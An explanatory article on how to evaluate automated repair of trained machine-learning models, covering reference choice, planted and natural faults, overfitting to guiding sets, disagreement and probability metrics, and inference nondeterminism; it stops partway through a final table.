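# Evaluating Automated Repair of Machine-Learning Models

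## What model repair is and what an evaluation has to show

Automated model repair uses software to change a trained machine-learning model so that it stops giving particular wrong or unwanted outputs. The software usually changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and sometimes its settings or the sequence of operations it performs. The main alternative is to retrain the model from scratch. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) lists three drawbacks of retraining: it can take days or weeks, the original data may be private or lost, and the new model may have new errors. However, a repair that corrects one output can also make others wrong.

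### A classifier and its faults

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Much repair research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cat and dog. A neural network that classifies these photographs consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels.

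One such classifier will serve as an example throughout. It comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which compares 16 repair tools, and it has an accuracy of 86.22% on CIFAR-10. On 5,000 test images, that is 4,311 right answers and 689 wrong ones. Suppose that 60 of the wrong answers are cats that the classifier labels as dogs. That number is invented, but Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found that this confusion was the most frequent error of a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained.

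It is not obvious whether those 60 cats amount to a "fault". In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake that a programmer made somewhere in the code. Sohn and colleagues point out that nobody makes such a mistake in a trained network. Wrong outputs emerge from training, and developers expect some of them. Researchers therefore identify a fault by its effects, as a pattern of outputs that disagree with a reference. The reference, which supplies the right output, can be human labels, another model, an earlier version of the same model, or a formal property. The model under repair is the trained model that the tool may change.

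Model repair starts from one fixed set of weights, so an evaluator can compare the model before and after repair, input by input. Repairing the program that trains the model is a different task. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) studies program repair, where the fault is a wrong loss function, a badly chosen learning rate or a missing layer. AutoTrainer, one of the tools it tests, monitors training for symptoms such as very slow progress and tries a list of built-in remedies in turn. You et al. left AutoTrainer out of their comparison because it debugs training code. Training is partly random, so the same corrected program can yield a good model on one run and a poor one on the next, and a fair evaluation of program repair needs several runs.

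### Kinds of repair

Some faults arise when engineers convert a model from one framework to another. A framework is a software library for building and running models, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and conversion lets a model run on devices that its original framework does not suit. The converted model should give the same outputs as the original, but converters can rearrange image data wrongly, lose a setting or alter weights slightly. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the original model took images of 224 by 224 pixels and the converted one took 299 by 299. The converter gave no warning, and the two models disagreed on 37% of images. Finding a conversion fault requires no human labels, because the original model's outputs serve as the reference. Engineers usually repair the converted model by copying the right setting, weights or operations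 from the original. They cannot always fix the converter instead, because its source code may be closed and some errors come from the user's configuration.

Most published tools correct wrong predictions, with labels as the reference. You and colleagues sort them by how much of the network they change:

- Model-level tools retrain the whole network or fine-tune it, which means training it further from its present weights, on data chosen or generated to resemble the failures.
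- Layer-level tools alter one layer or attach a small extra network that takes effect only near the failing inputs.
- Neuron-level tools look for the few neurons or weights most responsible for the error and change only those. The tool that Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *RepTran*, introduce changes 472 weights, about 0.01% of those in the block of layers it works on.

The argument for narrow changes is that they should not affect the model's other behaviour. Fine-tuning on a small set of failures can cause drawdown, a loss of accuracy on inputs unrelated to the fault.

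Another group of tools enforces a formal property, a statement that must hold for every input in some set. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a network that steers an aircraft and must never turn it towards a nearby attacker. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states the general problem. Given a network N with parameters θ⁰, a set of inputs A, a set of permitted outputs B and a limit k, is there a θ that differs from θ⁰ in at most k places, such that N_θ(x) lies in B for every x in A?

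Solving this exactly is hard even for a single layer. When a weight changes, the output changes, but so does the set of neurons that are switched on, and the output then jumps. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the jumps by splitting the network into two copies. One copy stays as it was and determines which neurons are on. The repair changes only the other copy, which computes the values. They show the method on a tiny network that outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The property demands an output between −1 and −0.8 for 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 for 1.5. With the two copies separated, the outputs depend on the weight changes Δ in a straight line:

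N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

A standard solver can find the smallest change that meets both requirements. Measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, with the other weights unchanged. The outputs then become −0.8 and −0.2. For many common networks, the method also works on infinite sets of inputs, such as every degree of fog between a clear image and a foggy one.

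Later work applies similar reasoning to fairness and control. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) seeks the smallest change to a network's final layer that satisfies fairness constraints. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs networks that control a system over time, where each change to the network affects the inputs it receives next. That method always terminates, but extending it to high-dimensional systems remains its main open problem. In all these cases, the proof covers only the inputs the property specifies, so an evaluator still has to measure how the repair affected the network's behavior on other inputs.

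Language models need a different kind of reference, because a prompt rarely has one right answer. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, repaired models that produced toxic text. Data for such repairs typically pair a bad output with a preferred one, and the tool updates either all the weights or only the layers most responsible for the bad output. Li and Wang then measured how toxic the new outputs were and how well the models still predicted ordinary text. Model editing is a narrower task that changes one stated fact. According to Ishimoto and colleagues, an editing tool receives a single prompt with its new answer, and evaluators check whether the model still gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. Their own repair tool instead receives a set of misclassified images that share an error, and the repair has to work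 on unseen images with that error.

### The loop inside a repair tool

Most repair tools use the same loop: they locate the likely source of the fault, propose a change, test it, accept or reject it, and eventually stop. Program repair used this scheme earlier, under the name "generate and validate". Arachne, a tool by Sohn and colleagues, is a clear example.

To repair the confusion of cats with dogs, Arachne starts with five misclassified cats and 200 images that the classifier gets right. It considers only the weights that lead into the last layer. For each it computes how strongly the loss on the misclassified images responds to that weight, and how much the weight contributes to the output. It keeps the weights that no other weight beats on both counts, about five on average. The tool then creates 100 candidate sets of new values for these weights. In every round each candidate moves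 towards the best values found so far, and Arachne puts the values into the network, runs the images and computes a score:

score = (N_patched + 1) / (L_wrong + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_right + 1)

N_patched is the number of misclassified images that are now right, and N_intact is the number of right ones that are still right. L_wrong and L_right are the losses on the two groups, and including them lets the score reflect progress too small to change a label. If a candidate corrected all five cats and brought both losses to zero without making any correct prediction wrong, it would score 6 + 201 = 207. Arachne keeps the candidate with the highest score and stops after 100 rounds, or after ten rounds without improvement.

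The acceptance rule is the test that a candidate must pass before the tool keeps it. The stopping rule is the condition under which the tool finishes or gives up, and the budget is the limit on time, candidates, model runs or labelled data. Other tools carry out the steps differently. For example, a solver proposes and checks a change in a single calculation, and in fine-tuning each training step is a small proposal that the tool normally accepts without a test.

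Whatever the design, the tool measures its success on the images that shaped the repair, so its final score is not independent evidence. For example, when Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to repair a classifier's errors on cats, they measured a break rate (the share of previously right inputs that the repair makes wrong) of 0.00 on the same 200 images that guided the search. On the full training and test data, the repaired classifier recognised more cats but also mislabelled some dogs that it had previously got right. The benefit was also modestly smaller on the test data, where the repair removed 21.3% of the cat-as-dog errors, compared with 27.5% in the training data.

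A repair is overfitted if it works on the inputs that guided it but fails on others with the same fault. Ishimoto and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes part of an image classifier until it has corrected every targeted error in the data used for the repair. In one case, the method corrected the classification of all 56 images that the classifier had wrongly put into a certain class, but only about 24% of 25 new images with the same error.

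Software engineers had already met this problem in program repair. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran two repair tools on 998 faulty student programs, using one test suite to guide the repairs and an independent suite to judge them. Patches that passed every guiding test often broke behaviour that those tests did not cover. When a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break passing tests as to fix failing ones. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that better tools cannot fully remove the problem, because without a complete specification any set of tests is only a partial check. The same reasoning applies to an image classifier, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible photograph.

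### Guiding, validation and test sets

The remedy is to divide the data by role. The guiding set, which many papers call the "repair set", contains the inputs that a tool uses to find the fault or to decide whether to accept a change. It normally includes inputs the model gets right as well as ones it gets wrong, because a tool given only failures can't detect when a change breaks correct behavior. The validation set is for choosing among finished candidates, and the test set is for computing the final score. Nobody should use the test set to make or choose a repair.

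Evaluators can easily overlook the need for a separate validation set. Many tools use random numbers, so repeated runs produce different repairs and someone has to pick one. Suppose a tool produces 20 repairs, each of which independently has a 50% chance of correcting any given faulty image. If the evaluator scores all 20 on the same 25 images and reports the best, that repair will correct about 17 images on average, or 68%, although its true rate is 50%. Scoring the chosen repair once on fresh images removes this upward bias.

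You and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into 45,000 for training, 5,000 for validation, 5,000 for guiding the repairs and 5,000 for the final test. They kept these sets separate because some earlier evaluations had used part of the test data to make the repair, or had used the test data to choose the best repair. They also cite interviews in which practitioners gave inconsistent evaluation as a reason for not adopting repair tools. A reader has to check how each set was used, because its name can be misleading. In one experiment, for example, Sohn and colleagues call the images for their final accuracy check a "validation set".

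### Four questions for an evaluator

Sotoudeh and Thakur require a repair to correct the known failures (efficacy), correct the model's behavior on similar inputs (generalization), leave its behavior on dissimilar inputs unchanged (locality), and take reasonable effort (efficiency). An evaluator therefore has to check whether the disagreement with the reference is gone, whether the fix holds on new inputs, what the repair harmed, and how much effort it took compared with simpler methods.

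No single number is enough to answer them all. Suppose a tool repairs the example classifier, and on the test set it now labels 45 of the 60 mislabelled cats correctly, while 50 dogs that it used to get right are now labelled as cats. The repair has removed three quarters of the fault, as measured on images it did not use. But accuracy has fallen from 86.22% to 86.12%, or from 4,311 correct images to 4,306. This small drop hides both changes, and the results for cats alone would make the repair look like a success. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is used for.

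Comparison with simpler methods often decides whether a specialised tool is worth using. In tests by Ishimoto and colleagues, plain fine-tuning took 84% less time than their search and corrected about 10% more of the targeted errors, in relative terms. But it also broke about 20% more right answers, which is a reason to consider the slower search. Other comparisons favour the simpler method more clearly. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited network weights directly and removed all 16 flaws it had detected, but ordinary fine-tuning repaired all 18 networks in the study at about three seconds a run. Kim and colleagues included random search as a sanity check, and it often beat AutoTrainer.

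## Choosing the reference and the faults

Before running a repair tool, an evaluator has to choose what to compare the model with and which faults the tool should repair. Either choice can change the tool's score even if the tool stays the same.

### What each reference can measure

After engineers convert a model from one framework to another, the usual reference is the original, or source, model. With this reference, evaluators don't need labels and can compare the two networks layer by layer. In *Fix-Con*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 40 reports of conversion problems. Twelve concerned weights, nine concerned the size of the input, and the rest involved preprocessing, the arrangement of image data, layer settings or the sequence of operations. Each of these has a counterpart in the source model. However, an evaluator who relies on the source model alone will miss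 every error that the two models share, such as labeling the same cat as a dog.

Engineers use an earlier version of the same model in a similar way when an update should leave existing behaviour alone. For some purposes, the new version has to match the old one exactly. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) mentions as examples stored answers and regression tests, which check that a new version still responds as the old one did. But a good update also corrects some errors, and a comparison with the old version counts each correction as a disagreement.

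Labels let an evaluator measure accuracy and so distinguish improvements from harm. They take human work, which limits the number of test inputs, and some may be wrong. Accuracy also stays the same when a model replaces one wrong answer with another, such as labeling a cat as a truck instead of a dog, even though the new error may matter more to a user.

A formal property can cover infinitely many inputs, but it restricts only the behaviour it specifies. For example, the aircraft network could satisfy its rule against turning towards an attacker by never turning.

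Researchers who damage a model on purpose have one more reference, the undamaged weights. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, added a known disturbance to five small language models and measured how far the repaired weights W were from the originals:

weight error = √( Σ‖W_repaired − W_original‖² / Σ‖W_damaged − W_original‖² )

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and Σ sums over the layers. The damaged model has an error of 1, and an exact restoration has an error of 0. Suppose a column of weights was (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), making it (4, 2). A repair that removes everything in the horizontal direction gives (0, 2). This removes the damage but also part of the original, so the weight error is 1/3.

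A small weight error is neither sufficient nor necessary for good behaviour. The models in this experiment had to complete sentences with an adjective such as "hot" or "cold". On a model called Pythia, one repair method left a weight error of 0.127 and no correct answers, while another left an error of 0.226 and 62% correct answers. On the damaged BERT model, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trained a small set of additional weights on top of the existing ones, using 32 examples of the task. The model then scored 97.4%, compared with 65.6% for the undamaged original, although its weight error of 1.014 meant that its weights were slightly further from the original than before the repair.

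Different weights can even produce identical outputs. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether language models can read, repair and write the weights of other networks. It reorders the neurons of its test networks so that a language model cannot rely on remembered positions. This does not change the networks' behaviour, but a number-by-number comparison of weights would show a large error. An evaluator with access to undamaged weights therefore still needs to test the model's outputs. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) compares the published, damaged and repaired weights, and also the three models' answers to 200 problems that no repair session used.

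### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that a converted model disagrees with its source on a share D of the test inputs. Even without labels, D limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. Let mᵢ be 1 if the converted model is right on input i and 0 if it is wrong, and let rᵢ be the same for the source. With n inputs,

accuracy of converted model − accuracy of source = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − rᵢ)

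Where the two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so mᵢ − rᵢ = 0. Where they differ, which happens on Dn inputs, mᵢ − rᵢ is −1, 0 or 1. The sum therefore lies between −Dn and Dn, and

|accuracy of converted model − accuracy of source| ≤ D

The example classifier, used here as the source, has an accuracy of 86.22% on 5,000 images. If a converted copy disagrees with it on 2% of those images, the copy's accuracy on them must lie between 84.22% and 88.22%. This limit applies only to the inputs on which the evaluator measured D. The derivation also shows that inputs on which the models agree don't affect the difference in accuracy, so an evaluator can find the exact difference by labelling only the 100 images on which they disagree.

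Equal accuracy, however, does not imply agreement. Two classifiers with 689 errors each may make the same errors on the same images and never disagree. If they never err on the same image, they disagree on 1,378 images, or 27.56%. This is the maximum, because at least one classifier must be wrong whenever they disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states the general rule that disagreement, which it calls "churn", is at most the sum of the two error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) applies this rule to a baseline model with error rate R and an alternative whose error rate is at most ε higher. The two can disagree on up to 2R + ε of the inputs.

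Such hidden changes are common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 1,707 published evaluations of language models compressed to save memory. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, but in half of those, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right, though exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small test. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already reported the pattern. In most of its comparisons, compression changed accuracy by 2% or less, but some methods changed as many as 13.6% of the answers.

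Large disagreement between equally accurate models is also a sign that both could be better. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a procedure that uses substantial disagreements to correct models that predict probabilities. Each correction reduces their squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the procedure ends when the models agree on almost all inputs.

### Errors copied from the reference

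A repair that achieves full agreement also copies the reference's mistakes. Suppose that an evaluator has labels for 1,000 inputs and counts how often each model is right:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Converted model right | 820 | 20 |
| Converted model wrong | 100 | 60 |

The source has an accuracy of 92% and the converted model 84%. Suppose also that the models give different wrong answers on 15 of the 60 inputs in the last cell. They then disagree on 100 + 20 + 15 = 135 inputs, or 13.5%.

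Now a tool repairs the converted model so that it matches the source on every input, which reduces disagreement to zero and raises accuracy to 92%. The repair corrects 100 errors and introduces 20 new ones, but it does not correct the answers to the 60 inputs that both models got wrong. An evaluator who looked only at disagreement would call this a perfect repair, although 80 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

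Copying the reference improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Here it corrects 100 and introduces 20. A repair guided by labels could in principle correct the 100 errors and keep the 20 right answers, for an accuracy of 94%. If the two numbers were reversed, full agreement with the reference would lower accuracy by eight percentage points. That could happen when the reference is an old version and the model under repair is a better one with a small new fault.

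When converting a model, engineers may still want full agreement with the source, because they want a faithful copy and can deal with the source's errors separately. In other cases, combining references is safer. *AIPC* (2026), a system that prepares models for specialised chips, locates errors by comparing the chip's outputs with those of the original full-precision model. It also rejects any change that fails an accuracy requirement.

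### Natural faults, mutated models and damaged weights

Evaluators can collect faults that arose naturally, create faulty models by altering the training program, or damage trained weights directly. These options differ in how realistic the faults are, how much the evaluator knows about the right fix, and how easy the faults are to repair.

Naturally occurring faults are the most realistic, but often nobody knows the right fix. When a classifier confuses cats with dogs, for example, the labels supply the right answers but do not show which weights to change. Conversion faults, such as the 15 faulty conversions that Louloudakis and colleagues tried to repair, are an exception because the source model contains the correct values.

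When the fault is a developer's mistake in the training program, evaluators usually rely on published collections of faults. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) checked 305 faults from five such collections. Most came from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The researchers required the faulty code, the fix and the training data to match the original report, and the data to be realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. After relaxing the data conditions for faults that don't depend on the data, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. One fault that failed their conditions had training data made up of 10,000 rows of ones and 10,000 rows of zeros. For another, the accepted Stack Overflow answer corrected how the program scaled its data, but the collection's fix also changed several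 unrelated settings.

Altering a training program to introduce a fault, or "mutating" it, provides a known fix, because undoing the change repairs the fault. A tool called DeepCrime takes a program that trains a good model, makes one harmful change, such as lowering the learning rate, and trains the model again. Other tools mutate a model after training, for example by deleting a layer or adding random noise to weights. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023) chose DeepCrime in *Repairing DNN Architecture* because changes after training, though quicker to make, are less realistic. DeepCrime's changes imitate mistakes that developers have reported, but it makes only one at a time. The faults that Jahangirova and colleagues examined involved 1.8 changes on average and as many as 13. Even in combination, DeepCrime's changes could reproduce only 20% of those faults, partly because the tool does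 not support one of the two frameworks involved.

Evaluators who create faults also control how difficult they are. The 2023 study started with 850 mutated models. It discarded those with less than 10% of the original model's accuracy because their faults might be too easy to detect and repair. It also discarded those less than 15% worse than the original because their faults might be too hard. Further filtering left 25 models. The results therefore cover faults of medium severity and provide little evidence about small losses of accuracy, which developers are more likely to overlook.

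An evaluator who damages weights directly knows the fault most exactly, but this is the least realistic option. Bolla and colleagues altered 64 columns of weights in each of two layers, in a direction that favoured hesitation words over the right answers. The accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, fell from 75% to 2%. A fixed formula that removes one direction from the suspicious columns restored it to 74.5%. This was an easy test because the damage had the form that the formula removes. Planted damage can also leave traces that help a tool find it.

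The same kind of edit did little to correct errors that arose naturally. Bolla and colleagues applied it to undamaged models, choosing its strength three times with different development prompts, and tested each result on 96 prompts. Qwen2.5 went from 45 right answers to 46, 46 and 47, SmolLM2 from 29 to 28, 28 and 29, and Pythia from 10 to 8, 5 and 5. A high score for repairing planted damage is therefore weak evidence that a tool can correct naturally arising errors.

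An evaluator also has to check that the test inputs reveal the planted fault. The fault planted in BERT lowered accuracy on one test only slightly, from 65.6% to 65.1%, so a tool that did nothing would have seemed to succeed. On a second test, which had different sentence structures and distracting clauses, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 13.0%.

The tool must also have what it needs to repair the fault. Marasini and colleagues count a task as valid if a reference solution scores at least 0.5 out of 1 and beats a simple baseline by at least 0.2. Of their 42 tasks, 39 qualify. But only 21 of the 42 have a reference solution that uses no more information than the language model receives. The other reference solutions have access to more, such as prompts on which to train the weights. A language model's low score on those tasks may reflect missing information as well as a lack of skill.

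### One fault, several correct fixes

A known fix makes scoring simple, but other fixes may work just as well. If a model has learned too little, for example, a developer might raise the learning rate, train for longer or change the optimiser (the method that turns errors into weight changes). Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters in a 2025 study of program repair, using a benchmark of 25 artificial faults made with DeepCrime and nine real faults from Stack Overflow. Some tools did not work on every model and some experiments took too long, so the researchers tested fault localisation (identifying which settings are wrong) on 22 faults and repair on 30.

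The search for alternative fixes started from each faulty program and changed one setting at a time. It trained every variant ten times and averaged its performance. It then continued, for up to 48 hours, from the five best variants that did at least as well as the program they came from. Any variant that matched or beat the known fix counted as another correct fix.

The search found an average of 69 alternatives per artificial fault and 28 per real fault, but the number varied widely between faults. Three faults in a classifier of handwritten digits account for 701 of the 899 alternatives for artificial faults, and the search found none for four of the 22 faults.

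The researchers then scored four specialised localisation tools and GPT-4, a language model that is now old. Recall is the share of a fix's changed settings that the tool had identified as faulty. When there were several fixes, they compared each tool's answer with the one it matched best.

| Tool | Recall with one known fix | Recall with alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
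| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Counting alternative fixes changed the gaps between the tools but not their order. On the artificial faults, DeepFD, Neuralint and UMLAUT all scored 0.31 when only the known fix counted. When alternatives also counted, they scored 0.68, 0.50 and 0.35 respectively.

Part of this increase is automatic, because any answer, even a random guess, is more likely to match a correct fix when more fixes count as correct. Scoring random guesses against the same alternatives would show how much of the increase to discount, but the comparison does not include such a baseline. Recall also favours tools that give long lists of answers. GPT-4 gave 6.5 answers per fault on average, and only 39% of the fault types it named belonged to the known fix.

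For repair, scoring against one known fix was even more misleading. Kim and colleagues took the patches that significantly improved a model and measured what share of the known fix's changes each one contained. On artificial faults, patches from the GPT models averaged 0.18 against the known fix alone and 0.92 when alternative fixes also counted. Random search and the more sophisticated search methods HEBO and BOHB averaged 0.85 against the known fix. Their patches changed about 80% to 90% of the settings, so they were likely to include the right ones.

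The results look very different when the score is based on how well the repaired model performs:

improvement rate = (M_patch − M_faulty) / (M_fix − M_faulty)

M is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. If a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% and a patch raises it to 74%, the improvement rate is 24/30 = 0.8. The median improvement rate was 1.0 for GPT-4, 0.55 for random search and HEBO, and 0.45 for BOHB. An evaluator who judged patches by their similarity to the known fix would therefore have ranked GPT-4, which typically recovered all of the lost performance, below methods that typically recovered about half of it.

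A tool can achieve a high improvement rate without finding the fault. The benchmark includes seven different faults in a program that trains a news article classifier. For every fault, all three GPT versions in the study brought the classifier to an average accuracy of 81%, close to the original 82%. In a preliminary test, telling the model which settings were faulty made little difference. These results suggest that the GPT models proposed good standard settings for a familiar task instead of diagnosing each fault.

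Two of the nine real faults are of little use for judging how good the tools are. They are the unrealistic examples described above, which the same five researchers criticise in their study of fault collections. On the fault with rows of ones and zeros, random search and all three GPT versions reached 100% accuracy. On the fault with wrongly scaled data, the known fix reached 99%, but every tool left the model at between 10% and 13%, because none of them could change how the program prepared its data.

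## Measuring disagreement before and after a repair

To find the disagreement rate of a classifier, an evaluator runs the model under repair and the reference on the same n inputs and counts the inputs on which their predicted classes differ:

D = (inputs with different predicted classes) / n

Computing D before and after the repair gives only the net change, because a repair can resolve some disagreements and create others:

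D_after = D_before − (resolved − created) / n

Suppose a converted copy of the example classifier disagrees with its source on 100 of the 5,000 test images before a repair and on 60 afterwards. The repair may have resolved 40 disagreements and created none, or resolved 70 and created 30. The second case is more worrying because the repair changed predictions that already matched the source. The evaluator has to compare the predictions image by image to tell the two cases apart.

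Published rates also differ in what they count. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* defines a "flip" as an answer that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so swapping one wrong answer for another does not count. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* compares two compressed versions of a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their accuracies are only 0.58 percentage points apart, but their answers differ on 28.7% of the problems. One version is right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems, and both give different wrong answers on the other 11%. If a repair is meant to match a reference, those 11% are disagreements too.

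### Scores and probabilities

A formula called softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Two models can predict the same class but give it very different probabilities. This matters if other software uses the probabilities, for example to send uncertain cases to a person.

One way to check a conversion is to require every score to match the original within a tolerance δ. The top class's lead over any other class can then shrink by at most 2δ, so an image keeps its label if its top class leads by more than 2δ. With δ = 0.01, only images with a lead of 0.02 or less can change class.

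Counting exactly equal outputs is less informative than counting changed answers. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two language models that answer each question by choosing from a fixed list of options. They recorded the answers to 2,400 questions, restarted the server with the same settings and asked the questions again. For one compressed version of the smaller model, 15% of the outputs were bit-for-bit identical, and five answers changed. For another, 77% of the outputs were identical, but 20 answers changed.

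Two common measures compare whole sets of probabilities. If the reference gives class k the probability p_k and the model under repair gives it q_k, then

total variation = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

KL divergence = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one set into the other. KL divergence is especially large when the reference considers a class likely and the other model considers it very unlikely. Here are two invented photos:

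| | Source (cat, dog, other) | Converted model | Total variation | KL divergence | Class changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.46, 0.48, 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| Photo B | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.144 | No |

For a single photo, neither measure is enough to tell whether the class changed. Averaged over many outputs, total variation is a good guide to the share of choices that changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* examines 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. The ratio of the share of changed next-word choices to the total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means roughly 2% of the choices changed.

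KL divergence is harder to interpret. When the scores shift by a small amount ε, the top option's lead changes in proportion to ε, while KL grows with ε², so the share of changed choices grows roughly with the square root of KL. The factor relating that share to the square root of KL varied fourfold between models and texts. An evaluator can use KL to compare repairs of one model on one test set, but should be wary of comparing KL values from different test sets.

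Even the near one-to-one relation between total variation and changed labels may not hold for repairs. Compression raises the top option's lead about as often as it lowers it. But a repair tool deliberately moves particular outputs across a class boundary, so it could change more labels for the same total variation.

### Outputs other than a single label

A comparator is the rule that decides whether two outputs count as different, and it must suit the type of output. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, show how much the choice of comparator matters. They tested the ONNX Optimizer, a tool that simplifies models by merging or deleting operations, by comparing 130 models before and after optimisation. ONNX is a file format for exchanging models between frameworks. The optimised model should behave exactly like the original, so the original serves as the reference.

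For the 93 classifiers, they compared the ranked lists of the top one, five and ten classes using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of classes that kept their order minus the share that changed it. In a list of five, swapping two neighbours reverses one of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They counted any value below 1 as a difference, and 28 of the classifiers had at least one. The top class never changed, so an evaluator who compared only the predicted class would have found no disagreement. In the most extreme case, a version of ResNet50, the top five differed on 2% of images and the top ten on 13%.

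Object detectors draw boxes around the things they recognise. Boxes are usually compared by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For the detector YOLOv3, the average IoU between the boxes before and after optimisation was 84.8%, which is what shifting a box sideways by about 8% of its width would give. Yet the F1 score, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, was 99.45%. F1 counts a box as correct once its IoU passes a threshold, so shifts too small to bring the IoU below that threshold do not lower the score. A shift of this size might matter for a robot that has to grasp the object, though it hardly matters for sorting photos.

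For generated text, Louloudakis and Rajan used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Of the seven language models, only GPT-2 produced different text, in less than 0.001% of its outputs. BLEU is suitable here because the two texts should be identical, but it is less suitable when the wording may legitimately change, since removing "not" from a long answer barely lowers the score.

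### The noise floor

A model can also give different outputs for the same input. An evaluator should measure how often this happens, called the noise floor, before attributing any disagreement to a fault.

One cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines gives the example that a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In the software that runs language models, the order often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together. Other people's requests can therefore change an answer on a busy server.

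Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off so that the model always output the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). It still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company made the software always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

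Long answers are especially sensitive, because every token depends on the ones before it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. More than 90% of the answers differed somewhere between the combinations with a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. An evaluator who compares whole texts under varying conditions could find over 90% disagreement between a model and itself. Comparing only the final answers is more useful, but those can vary too. On a test of 30 harder problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy in the 16-bit format was nine percentage points.

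Some serving software, such as SGLang, now has a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, in 50 trials, SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt length in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode.

Classifiers usually have a lower noise floor because they produce one prediction instead of a long chain of tokens. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) trained 180 text classifiers and found that repeating an input under identical conditions gave identical scores. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch shape changed no labels. But changing the padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch the same length, changed about 10% of the labels. In some of the classifiers, padding shifted the recorded position of every real word, so the network received a different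 input.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness when devices decode image files differently. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test of the same photos on five phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but not with the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The likely cause was the phones' software for opening JPEG files, because the decoded images already differed. Chips can also affect results. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), one operation produced three different outputs across 10,000 runs with the same input on AMD hardware.

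Blagojevich and Sunderland put such effects beside a deliberate change to the model. They counted how many of the 2,400 answers changed when they restarted the server, switched to other serving software, changed the batch size or compressed the weights:

| What changed | Smaller model | Larger model |
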